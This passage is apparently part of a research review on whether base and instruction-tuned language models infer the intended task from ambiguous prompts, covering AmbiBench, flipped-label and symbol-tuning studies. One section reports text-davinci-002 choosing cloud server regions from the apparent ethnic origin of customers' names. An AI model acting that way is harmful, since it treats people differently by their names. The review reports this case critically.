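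Mistakes in the prompts may explain some failures. On the toxicity data, explanations raised text-davinci-002's use of most distractors to between 88% and 96% but left capital letters at 52%. The published explanation for a comment without capitals describes it as containing them. The published wordings for negation are also inconsistent about whether 1 means that a sentence has a negation or lacks one. If the researchers ran these versions, the results for both features understate how well steering can work.

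No such explanation accounts for the punctuation result. Eight contrary examples raised text-davinci-002's use of punctuation from 0.9% to 2.0% of the test reviews, so it still followed sentiment on 98%. In the earlier arithmetic, each such example multiplied the odds by four, so eight would overturn prior odds of about 65,000 to 1. Either the model has an enormous prior for sentiment, or it gives these examples very little weight, or it barely detects the punctuation. The same eight examples moved davinci from 1.7% to 26.9%, although the two models were almost identical on this pair of features at baseline. An instruction had more effect on text-davinci-002, moving it to about 15% and davinci only to 2.0%. Across all the distractors in the reviews, contrary examples brought davinci to 53.6% and text-davinci-002 to 39.6%, while instructions brought davinci to 8.7% and text-davinci-002 to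 38.9%.

### Could davinci judge entailment at all?

Saying that davinci "prefers" genre to entailment implies that it could have used entailment. It may sort by genre because it can't recognize entailment, just as someone who doesn't know Latin might sort Latin sentences by length.

The steering results offer a rough test of whether davinci can judge entailment but leans towards genre. If so, examples that rule genre out should reveal the ability. When Si and colleagues replaced half the examples with ones that favoured entailment, davinci's use of genre fell from 88.5% to 46.6%. It then agreed with entailment 53.4% of the time, which is close to chance, so it had stopped favouring genre but did not switch to entailment. Across all three datasets, disambiguating examples for the default raised its use of the default by 12.9 points, from 39.5% to 52.4%. None of the four changes took davinci's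 entailment score above 55% with any distractor.

On MultiNLI, the claim that davinci preferred genre to entailment is mostly unsupported. It clearly responded to genre, but nothing in the study shows that it could have used entailment instead. On BoolQ, by contrast, changing only the labels to "yes" and "no" raised davinci's score for the correct answer from 38.2% to 68.8% on questions where the distractor pointed the other way. Davinci could therefore answer many of these questions but did not when the labels were digits, so it did fail to settle on the customary task. For toxicity, no change raised either model's average above 61%, and the even split at baseline may well mean that both models had trouble detecting the feature.

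This doesn't show that base models in general lack the ability. Code-davinci-002, the base model from which OpenAI made text-davinci-002, did well on the HANS entailment pairs. Some of the gap on MultiNLI may therefore come from better pretraining rather than instruction tuning. The objection also applies to the tuned model. Text-davinci-002 never got past 52% on word overlap in MultiNLI, so its apparent preference for entailment over overlap may partly be an inability to detect overlap.

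### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

If a model uses its instructions, it should perform worse when given a bad one. To test this, Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some templates asked a sensible question, such as "Are we justified in saying that" followed by the second sentence. Some asked for a different task, such as judging whether one sentence paraphrases the other or whether the text is sports news. Others put an irrelevant remark between the sentences, such as a warning that boiling bonito flakes for more than a few seconds makes the stock too strong. A final group added no words to the sentences.

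With 16 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 did about equally well with sensible, misleading and irrelevant templates, and worse only when there were no added words. This agrees with the later finding that an instruction hardly affects davinci. The instruction-tuned model T0 was not clearly more sensitive to what the template said. Webson and Pavlick compared the 11-billion-parameter T0 with T5, the model it was made from, after training both on 16 examples. T5 did significantly better with sensible templates than with either mildly or wildly misleading ones. For T0, only the gap between sensible and wildly misleading templates was significant. Webson and Pavlick call T0 "too robust" because its scores hold up even when the instruction asks for something else.

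This may not contradict the results for text-davinci-002, because the instruction in Si and colleagues' prompts agreed with the examples. Here, the labels followed entailment whatever question the template contained, so a model that ignored "is this sports news?" was following the pattern in its 16 labelled examples, which is arguably the right response.

Failure to follow the instruction is harder to excuse when the prompt has no examples. T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, was the only model to do significantly better with sensible templates than with every other kind. But it scored 78% on entailment both when the template asked a proper entailment question and when it asked whether the second sentence was grammatical. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed the instruction would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%.

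The answer words mattered more than the template. A smaller T0 learned entailment substantially faster when the template asked whether the paragraph starts with "the" and the answers were "yes" or "no" than when it asked a proper entailment question and the answers were "cat" or "dog". This fits the suspicion that "yes" and "no" made text-davinci-002 more likely to return to its default.

### People given the same prompts

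Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with such prompts. They found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72%, as T0++ did, when the only added words were a complaint about inflections in Middle English. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, tested this assumption with online workers and kept the responses of 504 after excluding those who had rushed.

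Each worker saw one test item and answered yes or no. For the misleading templates, the researchers chose sentence pairs for which following the instruction and judging entailment give opposite answers. In one pair, the first passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and the second sentence calls a female rabbit a buck. The two share many words, so a worker who follows the instruction to look for similar words would answer yes, while one who judges entailment would answer no.

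People mostly did what the misleading instruction asked. T0++, Flan-T5 (a model tuned on a larger collection of instructions) and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to judge entailment anyway. GPT-4 behaved more like people overall, but erratically. When asked whether two texts had the same meaning, people never gave the entailment answer, while GPT-4 and T0++ always did.

People given irrelevant remarks still judged entailment. They scored 79% with the complaint about inflections, against 83% for T0++ and 75% for GPT-4. (The pairs were easier than those in the 2021 study, so the 79% and the earlier 72% are not directly comparable.) So people have a default of this kind too. They might not see entailment in Si and colleagues' bare digits, though, because here the second sentence usually appeared as a quoted question above yes-or-no buttons, which is a strong hint.

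In a small pilot, Webson and colleagues gave students 32 items in a row and told some of them after each item whether their answer matched the entailment label. A student given the paraphrase instruction soon worked out that the labels didn't mark paraphrases. Among students given the grammar instruction, one eventually found the real task and another never settled on any. The feedback led some people to reinterpret the instruction, and T0 may have been right to do the same with 16 examples.

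### Instructions that reverse a familiar task

More recent tests drop the ambiguity and state a rule that conflicts with habit. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, asked instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models to pick a wrong option in a multiple-choice quiz, to give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or to return twice the answer to a sum. Their measure deals with the ability objection directly. It is the share of cases in which the model still gives the usual answer, counted only over questions that it got right under the usual instruction:

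$$\text{failure rate}=P(\hat y^{\,\text{ns}}=y\mid \hat y^{\,\text{s}}=y).$$

Here $y$ is the usual correct answer, $\hat y^{\,\text{s}}$ is the model's response to the standard instruction, and $\hat y^{\,\text{ns}}$ is its response to the non-standard instruction.

On a school reading-comprehension test, the 0.8-billion-parameter model failed in 95.7% of these cases and the 27-billion-parameter model in 4.2%. On two sets of science questions, the failure rate fell from 79.8% to 0.5% and from 70.6% to 1.4%. On one arithmetic dataset, however, the 27-billion model reverted to the ordinary answer more often than the 9-billion one. All the models were instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows an effect of size but can't isolate the effect of tuning. The failures do show that instruction tuning alone doesn't guarantee that a plain instruction will override a model's default.

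Extra reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the user's words either. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known puzzles and competition problems so that the familiar solution no longer applied. They found that reasoning models often overrode the stated conditions and solved the familiar version.

Developers can train a model specifically to follow users' instructions about which features of a text to rely on. In *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2024) added instructions to focus on or ignore a named feature to the training data, so the same text appears with different correct answers depending on the instruction. If the instruction is to focus on a feature that usually counts as a distraction, the correct answer is the label that feature predicts, even if the dataset's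 own label differs; if the instruction is to ignore the feature, the correct answer is the dataset's label. They report that the trained models also follow such instructions for features that were not in the training data.

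## Do instruction-tuned models identify the intended task better than base models?

Nearly every prompt in the experiments so far is usually associated with a particular task, so a model could score well by doing that task and ignoring the clues in the prompt. The prompts in AmbiBench, a set of tests that Tamkin and colleagues published in December 2022, have no such usual task.

### Six features in three pairs

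In each AmbiBench task, a model labels sentences X or Y according to one feature, such as whether the sentence mentions a human or an animal. Each feature is paired with another, and every sentence has a value for both.

| Features in the pair | Example sentence |
|---|---|
| Human or animal; indoors or outdoors | The surveyor is in the lagoon. |
| Religious or secular leader; "he" or "she" | She is in the courtroom with the ayatollah. |
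| Proper or common noun; negated or not | Hermione Granger has not been in the grocery store. |

A program builds the sentences from short word lists, which allow 2,800 combinations, including unlikely ones such as a worm in a courtroom. Tamkin and colleagues left out punctuation and capital letters because people may detect these much more easily than models do. This avoids a problem that may affect Si and colleagues' punctuation result, since text-davinci-002 may have barely detected the final mark.

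For each prompt, the researchers randomly chose which feature of a pair determined the labels and which letter stood for which value. "The intended task" here means the feature chosen for that prompt, which a model can identify only from the instruction or the examples. A model that always preferred places to animals would do better when the labels depended on places and worse when they depended on animals, so on average the preference would not help it. In terms of the odds formula, the prior averages out, leaving how well a model uses the evidence.

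### Following an instruction

One experiment tests whether a model uses an instruction. The prompt contains the instruction, two labelled sentences and a third sentence for the model to label. This one follows the study's templates:

```
Output 'X' if the sentence contains a reference to an animal and 'Y' otherwise.

The duck is in the canyon.
>X
The critic is in the museum.
>Y
The hawk is in the courtroom.
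>
```

In the prompt, a duck outdoors is labeled X and a critic indoors is labeled Y, so the labels fit a rule about animals and a rule about places equally well. A hawk indoors gets an X under the animal rule and a Y under the place rule, and only the instruction specifies which rule applies. A second version of the prompt replaces the feature's name with "[category withheld]", so nothing in it shows which rule to use.

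Each model received 720 prompts with the full instruction and 720 with the category withheld. The researchers chose the layout at random, so about half the prompts used the arrow layout shown above and the rest marked the sentences and labels with "Q:" and "A:".

The researchers also recruited people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person saw a single prompt, so nobody could learn from one prompt to the next, and typed the letter into a box instead of picking it from a list. There were 33 people with the full instruction and 51 with the category withheld. (The paper calls the larger group's instruction "unambiguous", presumably a slip for "uninformative".)

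With the full instruction, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks, and text-davinci-002 and its successor text-davinci-003 came close. All the other models did relatively poorly, including the base models davinci and Jurassic-1 Jumbo (AI21's 178-billion-parameter model) and the tuned versions of OpenAI's smaller models curie, babbage and ada. Tamkin and colleagues conclude that a model must be both large and trained on human feedback to reliably follow even a simple instruction of this kind.

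This agrees with Si and colleagues' finding that an instruction hardly affected davinci, and it is better evidence because davinci is less likely to have been unable to recognise the relevant features. Recognising an animal is much easier than recognising entailment, and davinci could evidently detect features like these, since brief further training on ambiguous examples of other tasks made it perform as well as text-davinci-002.

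When the category was withheld, Jurassic-1 Jumbo and the base versions of ada, babbage and curie scored below the 50% expected from guessing between X and Y, because they often produced something else, such as Z, which is a reasonable continuation of X and Y. This probably lowered their scores with the full instruction too. Tamkin and colleagues found that even the smallest models always answer X or Y by the end of a 20-example prompt, but these prompts contained only two examples. They don't name davinci among the models with this problem, so the gap between davinci and text-davinci-002 probably mostly reflects how well each identifies the task.

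The human scores come from only 33 participants spread over six tasks. With five or six people per task, one wrong answer lowers a task's score by 17 to 20 points, so the narrow lead of people over text-davinci-003 is weak evidence that people identify the intended task better.

### A default that only people had

When the category was withheld, the best expected score was 50%. People and many of the models scored about that, except on negation, where people scored 100%.

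A prompt might label "The critic was not in the museum" as X and "Serena Williams is in the theatre" as Y, then ask for the label of "Jane Goodall could not be in the house". The answer is X if the rule concerns negation, but Y if it concerns proper nouns, since Jane Goodall, like Serena Williams, is a named person. When negation was the intended feature, people given prompts like this always chose the answer that fitted it.

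The participants can't have worked out the intended task from the prompt, because the prompt would have looked the same if the researchers had drawn proper nouns instead of negation. Someone who always sorts by negation will score 100% when negation is drawn and 0% when proper nouns are. If the two groups behaved alike, the participants who should have sorted by proper nouns scored close to 0%. So the 100% shows a default interpretation, which happened to match the task the researchers drew.

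Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people, but not models, have a bias that makes negation stand out. The sample is again small, with eight or nine people for each feature. If eight people were guessing, the chance that all of them would be right is 1 in 256, and the chance of this happening on at least one of the six features is about 2%. The bias is probably real, but the test is worth repeating.

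A model that shares people's default interpretation can be more useful to a user than one that splits evenly between interpretations. Someone who writes examples like the ones about Williams and Goodall and thinks the rule is obvious most likely means negation. A model with the same default would guess correctly without being told the rule. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 could follow a stated rule almost as well as people, but they did not share this default. Text-davinci-002's lean towards default features evidently doesn't extend to whatever people notice first.

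The odd phrase "[category withheld]" doesn't seem to affect the results, since davinci and text-davinci-002 scored about the same when Tamkin and colleagues replaced it with the invented word "wug".

### Learning from up to twenty examples

The other main experiment never states the category, so the task has to be inferred from the labels. A prompt contains 20 sentences from one pair. The model or person labels each sentence, then sees the correct letter before labeling the next. The two features vary independently, so animals appear indoors about as often as outdoors, and eventually the two rules give different labels for the same sentence.

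Each model again received 720 prompts. A GPT-style model processes text from left to right, so a later label cannot influence an earlier prediction. The researchers could therefore give it all 20 labelled sentences at once and read off the probability it assigned to each correct letter.

An ideal learner would need very few examples. After the first label, one rule about animals and one about places remain possible. Each further sentence has a 50% chance of separating them, so after $n$ examples the task is still open with probability $2^{-(n-1)}$. Even then, the learner can be right about the next sentence. Half the time the two rules give the same answer, and the other half it has to guess, so it is wrong on a quarter of such sentences. Its accuracy on the next sentence is therefore

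$$1-\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 2^{-(n-1)}=1-2^{-(n+1)}.$$

The table compares this learner with two cruder ones. The first always sorts by the same feature of a pair, whatever the examples show. The second looks for an earlier sentence of the same kind, such as another animal indoors, and copies its label, guessing if there is none. (These figures follow from the design of the experiment. They are not measurements of any model.)

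| Labelled examples seen | Ideal learner | Always uses the same feature | Copies the label of the same kind of sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 75% | 71.9% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 75% | 78.9% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 75% | 88.1% |
| 10 | 99.95% | 75% | 97.2% |

Each pair of features produces only four kinds of sentence, so once all four have appeared, the copying learner can get a perfect score without working out a rule. A model could therefore score highly late in the prompt without identifying the feature. The instruction experiment is a stricter test, because its third sentence always combines the features in a way that neither labelled sentence does.

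Tamkin and colleagues compared the models with a "Bayesian oracle", a computed learner that is always right once the examples settle the task and at chance until then. By that description, the oracle is one example behind the ideal learner in the table, because it gets no credit for sentences on which both rules agree. Every model still fell well short of it. But the oracle has an advantage because it considers only the two features that the researchers had in mind. A person who sees a duck labelled X and a critic labelled Y may also consider the length of the nouns or their first letters, and there is no reason why a model should consider only those two features.

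### Which models learned best

Tamkin and colleagues were surprised to find that text-davinci-002 did significantly better than the 96 human participants (16 for each feature). Text-davinci-003 also did better than the participants. People performed about as well as Jurassic-1 Jumbo and the base version of curie, and those two models did better than OpenAI's remaining models.

The table puts the two experiments side by side. It includes Flan-T5, which Tamkin and colleagues added in the conference version of the paper.

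| Model | Parameters | Training | With a full instruction | With up to 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 and 003 | not released | tuned | close to people | better than people |
| davinci | 175 billion | base | poor | worse than curie |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | 178 billion | base | poor | about level with people |
| curie | 6.7 billion | base | poor | about level with people |
| curie, tuned version | not released | tuned | poor | worse than base curie |
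| Flan-T5 | 11 billion | tuned | poor | worse than curie |
| T0++ | 11 billion | tuned | poor | near chance at best |

Instruction tuning alone clearly isn't enough for a model to identify the intended task. In the arrow layout, T0++ gave invalid answers, typically nouns. In the "Q:" and "A:" layout, it answered in the right form, but its accuracy stayed near chance. A model that consistently used one feature of each pair would have reached 75%, so T0++ did not do even that. Its size probably doesn't explain the result, because curie did much better with fewer parameters.

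Training on human feedback lowered accuracy at curie's size but raised it dramatically at davinci's. Wei and colleagues saw a similar drop in their smaller models. OpenAI's models are weak evidence that tuning helps a model learn from examples only above a certain size, because the tuned versions it offered at different sizes also came from different generations. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that a tuned model and its supposed base may differ in their number of parameters and in the amount and kind of training data. The tuning method is uncertain too. The conference abstract by Tamkin and colleagues credits reinforcement learning from human feedback, while a comment under the Alignment Forum post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* describes text-davinci-002's tuning as supervised.

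Davinci is also a weak baseline. Curie reliably beat it despite having about a twenty-sixth as many parameters, so the gap between davinci and text-davinci-002 probably overstates the general difference between large base models and tuned ones. The study did not include code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002's actual base model, which would have been the right comparison. Still, text-davinci-002 beat people, who did about as well as the best base models, so its lead doesn't depend on the choice of davinci.

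The result also seems to conflict with Si and colleagues' steering experiments, in which eight contrary examples barely moved text-davinci-002 towards punctuation. The difference may be due to how strongly the model prefers one feature by default. The steering examples had to overcome a strong preference for sentiment, while AmbiBench sets two ordinary features against each other, and the model has little preference for either. If so, text-davinci-002 learns well from examples when it has no strong preference, and its trouble with punctuation comes from its preference for sentiment (or from not noticing the punctuation). Another possibility is that a model can do well on AmbiBench by copying the label of a similar example. Copying from a similar review would have been much less reliable in the steering prompts, where half the labels went against sentiment.

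### How far the human comparison goes

Tamkin and colleagues caution against calling text-davinci-002 "superhuman" because their participants were only one sample, paid $12 to $13 an hour, and some may have grown tired or distracted over 20 nearly identical sentences. The researchers found no sign of bots or random guessing, and most participants spent between four and eight minutes on the task.

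People received some help that the models did not. In pilot runs, participants had given up in confusion or frustration, so the researchers added an introduction that asked people to continue the pattern and told them it might not be obvious at first. This small advantage makes the human result a little more surprising. However, people, unlike models, can get bored at sentence 15. A fairer comparison might pay people for each correct answer to give them a reason to keep looking for the rule.

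AmbiBench's sentences are also artificial. Templates let the researchers control when a prompt becomes unambiguous, and Tamkin and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores on synthetic tests correlated strongly with scores on natural ones. But they accept that AmbiBench leaves out much of the complexity of real requests, where the number of possible tasks may have no limit. For example, a request to tidy a spreadsheet doesn't list two possible readings and assign a letter to each.

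### Guessing a server's location from a name

Tamkin and colleagues imagined a more realistic case, in which an employee uses a language model to write commands for Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing provider. The employee wants to create a storage space, called a bucket, for each of several people. The prompt contains two solved examples, for Sato Tamotsu and Yuki Hashimoto. Both names happen to be Japanese, and both commands put the bucket in "ap-northeast-1", a server region in Japan. The next request is for Margaret Richards.

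The employee may want every bucket to be in the Japanese region, or each one to be near the person it is for. Both readings fit the two examples, and nothing in the prompt mentions a location.

Text-davinci-002 sometimes kept the Japanese region and sometimes chose another, depending on where the name seemed to come from. With names the researchers classed as White American, such as Trevor Fitzpatrick, it chose another region far more often than with Indian or Greek names, and that region was typically in the United States or Europe. When the researchers added one more example that paired a name of the same origin with a bucket in Japan, the model kept the Japanese region almost every time for other names of that origin.

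A single disambiguating example was therefore enough, but the employee would have to know to add it. A wrong region is easy to overlook in a real command, which can have many more settings than this one, and the command would probably run without an error. The problem might never have arisen if the first two names had belonged to people from different countries, so this kind of ambiguity is hard to prevent through careful wording alone.

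Tamkin and colleagues reasonably treat the use of the name as a fault that training should remove. A name is poor evidence of where someone lives, and a model that treats customers differently by the apparent origin of their names could cause problems well beyond storage. But the guess is not absurd, because an employee who had been assigning regions by location would have produced the same two examples.

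The study reports this test only for text-davinci-002, so it can't show whether instruction tuning makes the inference more or less common. But it does show that the model's default reading can vary. When only the customer changed, the model copied the region for one customer and inferred a new one for another.

### Performing a task without being able to name it

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether text-davinci-002 could name the feature that determined the labels. At the end of the 20-example prompts, by which point the labels had almost certainly made the task clear, they asked it "What is the [category withheld]?" They sorted ten answers for each feature by hand, according to whether the answer named the correct feature, a wrong one, or none.

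Text-davinci-003 often replied that it could not answer without more context, so the researchers changed the question to ask for its "best guess". They collected 20 answers for each feature, half in each layout.

Both models sometimes gave the right answer for religious leaders and proper nouns, but they struggled with the other four features. In early trials, text-davinci-002 could not name the task when the prompt used arrows, and the other models could not name it in either layout. The two models that had learned the tasks better than people did were usually unable to describe what they had learned.

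Copying would explain this, because a model that labels each sentence like an earlier one of the same kind never needs to represent "animal" or "outdoors" as the answer to a question about the category. But the question was a strange one. The prompt states that the category is withheld, so "The category is withheld" is a true answer, yet the researchers counted it as a failure. Text-davinci-003's response that context was missing can be defended in the same way. A plainer question, such as which words made the difference between X and Y, might have produced more correct answers.

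Users therefore could not reliably check which task a model had inferred by asking it. They would have learned more by testing it on a case where the likely interpretations lead to different answers, such as an animal indoors or a customer with a different kind of name.

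## What happens when the examples contradict the default?

AmbiBench's labels, X and Y, have no usual meaning, so it never required a model to go against the meaning of a label. A user can easily write a prompt that does, by marking every favourable review "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) includes an early comparison of base and tuned models on such prompts. The models it tested are now several generations old, but its two kinds of prompt are still useful for separating a model's defaults from what it learns from examples.

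### Flipped labels and arbitrary labels

This prompt has flipped labels. (The reviews are invented, but the layout and the label words follow the study.)

```
Input: A warm and very funny film.
Output: Negative Sentiment
Input: Two hours of tedium.
Output: Positive Sentiment
Input: The whole cast is superb.
Output:
```

A model that follows the examples will answer "Negative Sentiment", while one with a strong semantic prior (a tendency to use label words in their ordinary sense whatever the examples show) will answer "Positive Sentiment".

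The other kind of prompt has labels unrelated to the task:

```
Input: A warm and very funny film.
Output: Bar
Input: Two hours of tedium.
Output: Foo
Input: The whole cast is superb.
Output:
```

Here the label words don't help, so the model can learn that "Bar" goes with praise only from the examples. The digits in Si and colleagues' prompts worked in much the same way. When Jerry Wei and colleagues tried digits, letters and names of fruit as labels with code-davinci-002, accuracy stayed about the same in most cases.

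Arbitrary labels don't remove every expectation, though, because the reviews keep their meaning and a model may still associate reviews with judgements of sentiment. When Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced all the words in the inputs with other words, even the largest models did no better than chance on almost every dataset.

The researchers used seven datasets, covering film reviews, financial news, subjective and objective sentences, question types, duplicate questions, entailment and hate speech. Each prompt had 16 examples per label. They tested 100 items per dataset and drew new examples for each item. For the flipped prompts, they reversed a growing share of the labels, from none to all, and left out the question-type dataset, which has six labels.

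The answers were scored against the true labels, so a low score means that the model followed the examples with flipped labels. A model that scores 90% when the examples are labeled correctly should fall to 10% if every label is flipped and it follows them perfectly.

### PaLM and Flan-PaLM

The cleanest comparison is between PaLM and Flan-PaLM, which are matched at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. With all the labels flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance. Flan-PaLM kept the ordinary labels more often than PaLM did at every size and on every dataset tested. Even 32 examples that all contradicted the labels' usual meaning did not reverse its answers.

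Instruction tuning helped when the labels were "Foo" and "Bar". The 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat PaLM of the same size by 9.6 points on average and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Larger models gained less. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens both the semantic prior and the ability to learn from examples, but strengthens the prior more.

The evidence that instruction tuning improves learning from examples is less consistent than the evidence that it strengthens the prior. The small Flan-PaLM scored 28 points higher than its base model on film reviews, but 23 points lower on classifying sentences as subjective or objective. Flan-PaLM also scored close to zero on most datasets when the prompt had only one example per label, possibly because it didn't answer "Foo" or "Bar". This didn't happen with two or more examples per label.

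### OpenAI's models show the opposite pattern

Text-davinci-002's accuracy was 90.3% when the examples had correct labels and 22.5% when the labels were flipped. If it had followed the flipped labels perfectly, its accuracy would have fallen to 9.7%, so it mostly followed them. The accuracy of the base GPT-3 models, including davinci, fell only to about chance. In this comparison, the tuned model is much better at overriding the usual meaning of the labels.

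Jerry Wei and colleagues decline to credit instruction tuning for this, because they could not tell whether the two families started from the same base models. They had good reason to be cautious, since davinci was at chance on duplicate questions and entailment even with correct labels, and a model that can't do a task can't systematically reverse its answers. Text-davinci-002's actual base model was code-davinci-002, which was among the models that could learn from labels alone, so much of text-davinci-002's success may come from its better base. Still, its tuning, unlike Flan-PaLM's, evidently left it able to follow flipped labels.

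Text-davinci-002 followed the flipped labels, yet in the steering experiments eight contrary examples barely moved it from sentiment to punctuation. The mix of examples may explain part of this difference, since all 32 flipped-label examples contradicted the ordinary labels, while half of the 16 steering examples still agreed with sentiment. The tasks also differ. A model that follows flipped labels still sorts reviews by sentiment and only has to swap the names of the two groups, but to sort by punctuation it has to stop using sentiment altogether. Examples may therefore change what text-davinci-002 takes a label word to mean more easily than they change which feature it sorts by.

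The smaller text-curie-001, also a tuned model, was much better at learning arbitrary labels than at following flipped ones. It labelled 94% of film reviews correctly when the labels were "Foo" and "Bar", but followed flipped labels on the same kind of review only 20% of the time.

### Training on arbitrary symbols

If a model has learned to lean on label words, a developer can try training it on labels that carry no information. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, did this with Flan-PaLM. (The first author is again Jerry Wei, not the Jason Wei who led the work on FLAN.)

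Symbol tuning is meant to address a weakness in ordinary instruction-tuning data. When a prompt contains the instruction "Is this review positive or negative?" and matching labels, a model can answer correctly without using the examples. Symbol tuning removes the instruction and replaces each label with a random symbol, so the model has to infer the task from the examples.

The researchers built such prompts from 22 existing datasets, with two to ten examples per label. They drew the symbols from a pool of about 30,000 integers, letter combinations and ordinary words. The extra training took 1,000 steps for the largest model and 4,000 for the others, compared with between 21,000 and 60,000 for the original instruction tuning. None of the extra training used flipped labels.

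The table gives results on six two-label datasets that were in neither the instruction-tuning nor the symbol-tuning data. This study flipped the labels in the test set as well as in the examples, so a high score here means the model followed the flipped labels. Chance is 50%. The column for ordinary labels was calculated by averaging each dataset's published result for prompts without an instruction.

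| Flan-PaLM model | Ordinary labels | Flipped labels | Flipped, after more instruction tuning | Flipped, after symbol tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 76.3 | 26.5 | 26.3 | 53.0 |
| 62 billion | 80.0 | 23.8 | 24.2 | 57.5 |
| 62 billion, longer pretraining | 81.5 | 27.3 | 26.5 | 62.3 |
| 540 billion | 84.5 | 20.7 | 19.2 | 54.7 |

Before symbol tuning, flipping the labels on the examples had little effect. The largest model gave the true label 84.5% of the time when the examples were correct. When all eight examples were flipped, it still gave the true label up to 79% of the time.

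More instruction tuning for the same number of steps changed almost nothing, so the improvement came from the symbol data and not just from further training. The improvement is large, but it raises the models' average only to slightly above 50%, which Wei and colleagues say is not significantly better than guessing. They report that this matches or exceeds the average for the base PaLM models, and in that sense symbol tuning "restores" what the models lost in instruction tuning. Results varied by dataset, and on three of them, including subjective sentences and complaints on Twitter, the symbol-tuned models followed the flipped labels much better than chance.

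Symbol tuning also improved accuracy with arbitrary labels. Across eleven new datasets with no instruction in the prompt, where guessing would score 42.4%, accuracy rose from 44.2% to 52.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 58.1% to 63.6% for the 540-billion-parameter model.

The small model's starting score was barely better than guessing. This is partly because these prompts had four examples per label instead of 16, but the low score also casts doubt on the earlier finding that instruction tuning makes small models better at learning from arbitrary labels. Instruction-tuning collections usually include sentiment tasks, but Flan-PaLM's tuning data did not include the dataset of subjective and objective sentences, on which the small Flan-PaLM scored 23 points below PaLM. Some of the gain with "Foo" and "Bar" may therefore come from recognising a familiar task behind the strange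 labels. Instruction tuning would then have strengthened the model's prior for familiar tasks, which would help whenever the user meant one of them. This is an inference from a few datasets, and neither study tested it.

After symbol tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 6.3 points with an instruction and 7.3 without one when the labels had a relevant meaning, apparently because it had begun to treat every label as arbitrary. The larger models gained slightly in both settings. Their scores on two standard tests, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, changed by about a point or less.

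### Real words as arbitrary labels

Wei and colleagues also trained separate versions, each on only one type of symbol. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model show a difference between learning from examples and overriding a word's meaning.

| Symbols used in training | Accuracy with arbitrary labels, no instruction | Following flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 26.5 |
| Integers | 53.5 | 33.3 |
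| Letter combinations | 54.7 | 34.3 |
| Ordinary words | 54.9 | 54.8 |

Training with any of the three types of symbol improved learning from arbitrary labels by about the same amount, but only training with ordinary words brought the model above chance on flipped labels. A model trained with "4127" as a label has learned to use the examples, but it hasn't been trained to ignore what a word like "positive" normally means. The two larger models tested this way show the same jump on flipped labels after training with words, though their gains on arbitrary labels vary more between symbol types.

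When symbol data was mixed with instruction-tuning data, a share of about 16% was enough for most of the gains with arbitrary labels, but the models kept getting better at following flipped labels as the share rose.

### In-context steerability in newer models

A more recent study, *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, October 2025, revised 2026), compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Qwen3 (14 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

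The study distinguishes two uses of in-context examples. In capability elicitation, the examples draw out knowledge the model already has. Five solved science questions show a model what kind of answer to give, but its answer to the sixth would be the same without them. In-context steerability is the ability to use information in the prompt to override what the model would otherwise predict. To predict how a particular person will answer a survey question, a model has to adjust its prediction from the typical respondent to this one, and the only evidence about this person is in the prompt.

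To measure steerability, Sorensen and colleagues compiled Spectrum Suite, a set of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many tasks involve one person's opinions, ratings or preferences. Others involve random draws, such as flips of a biased coin, or texts of one kind, such as haiku. Each prompt describes a task and then lists examples. The researchers measure how well the model predicts each output from the earlier ones. They tried three prompt formats with each tuned model and reported the best result, so an unsuitable format is unlikely to explain a poor score.

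Out of 76 comparisons of accuracy, instruction tuning made the model significantly worse in 35, made no significant difference in 33 and made it better in 7. Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what the tuned models had trained for. The researchers ran the same experiment on eight tests of general ability, including science questions, reading comprehension and film-review sentiment. Here tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons, left it unchanged in 13 and lowered it in 2. (Both sets of published counts fall one short of the total.)

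These counts don't show how large the losses were. The next table gives base and tuned accuracy on five multiple-choice tasks that the researchers set aside to test their remedy.

| Task | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's answers to the World Values Survey | 42.1 → 40.4 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 41.6 → 39.4 |
| A UK resident's opinions | 24.4 → 22.4 | 20.3 → 22.0 | 20.2 → 19.0 |
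| Preferences between flights | 41.2 → 40.6 | 43.7 → 40.8 | 42.0 → 40.2 |
| A person's preferred chatbot reply | 38.0 → 44.6 | 52.0 → 46.3 | 36.0 → 39.5 |
| The number game | 64.3 → 65.6 | 69.8 → 71.0 | 62.5 → 67.5 |

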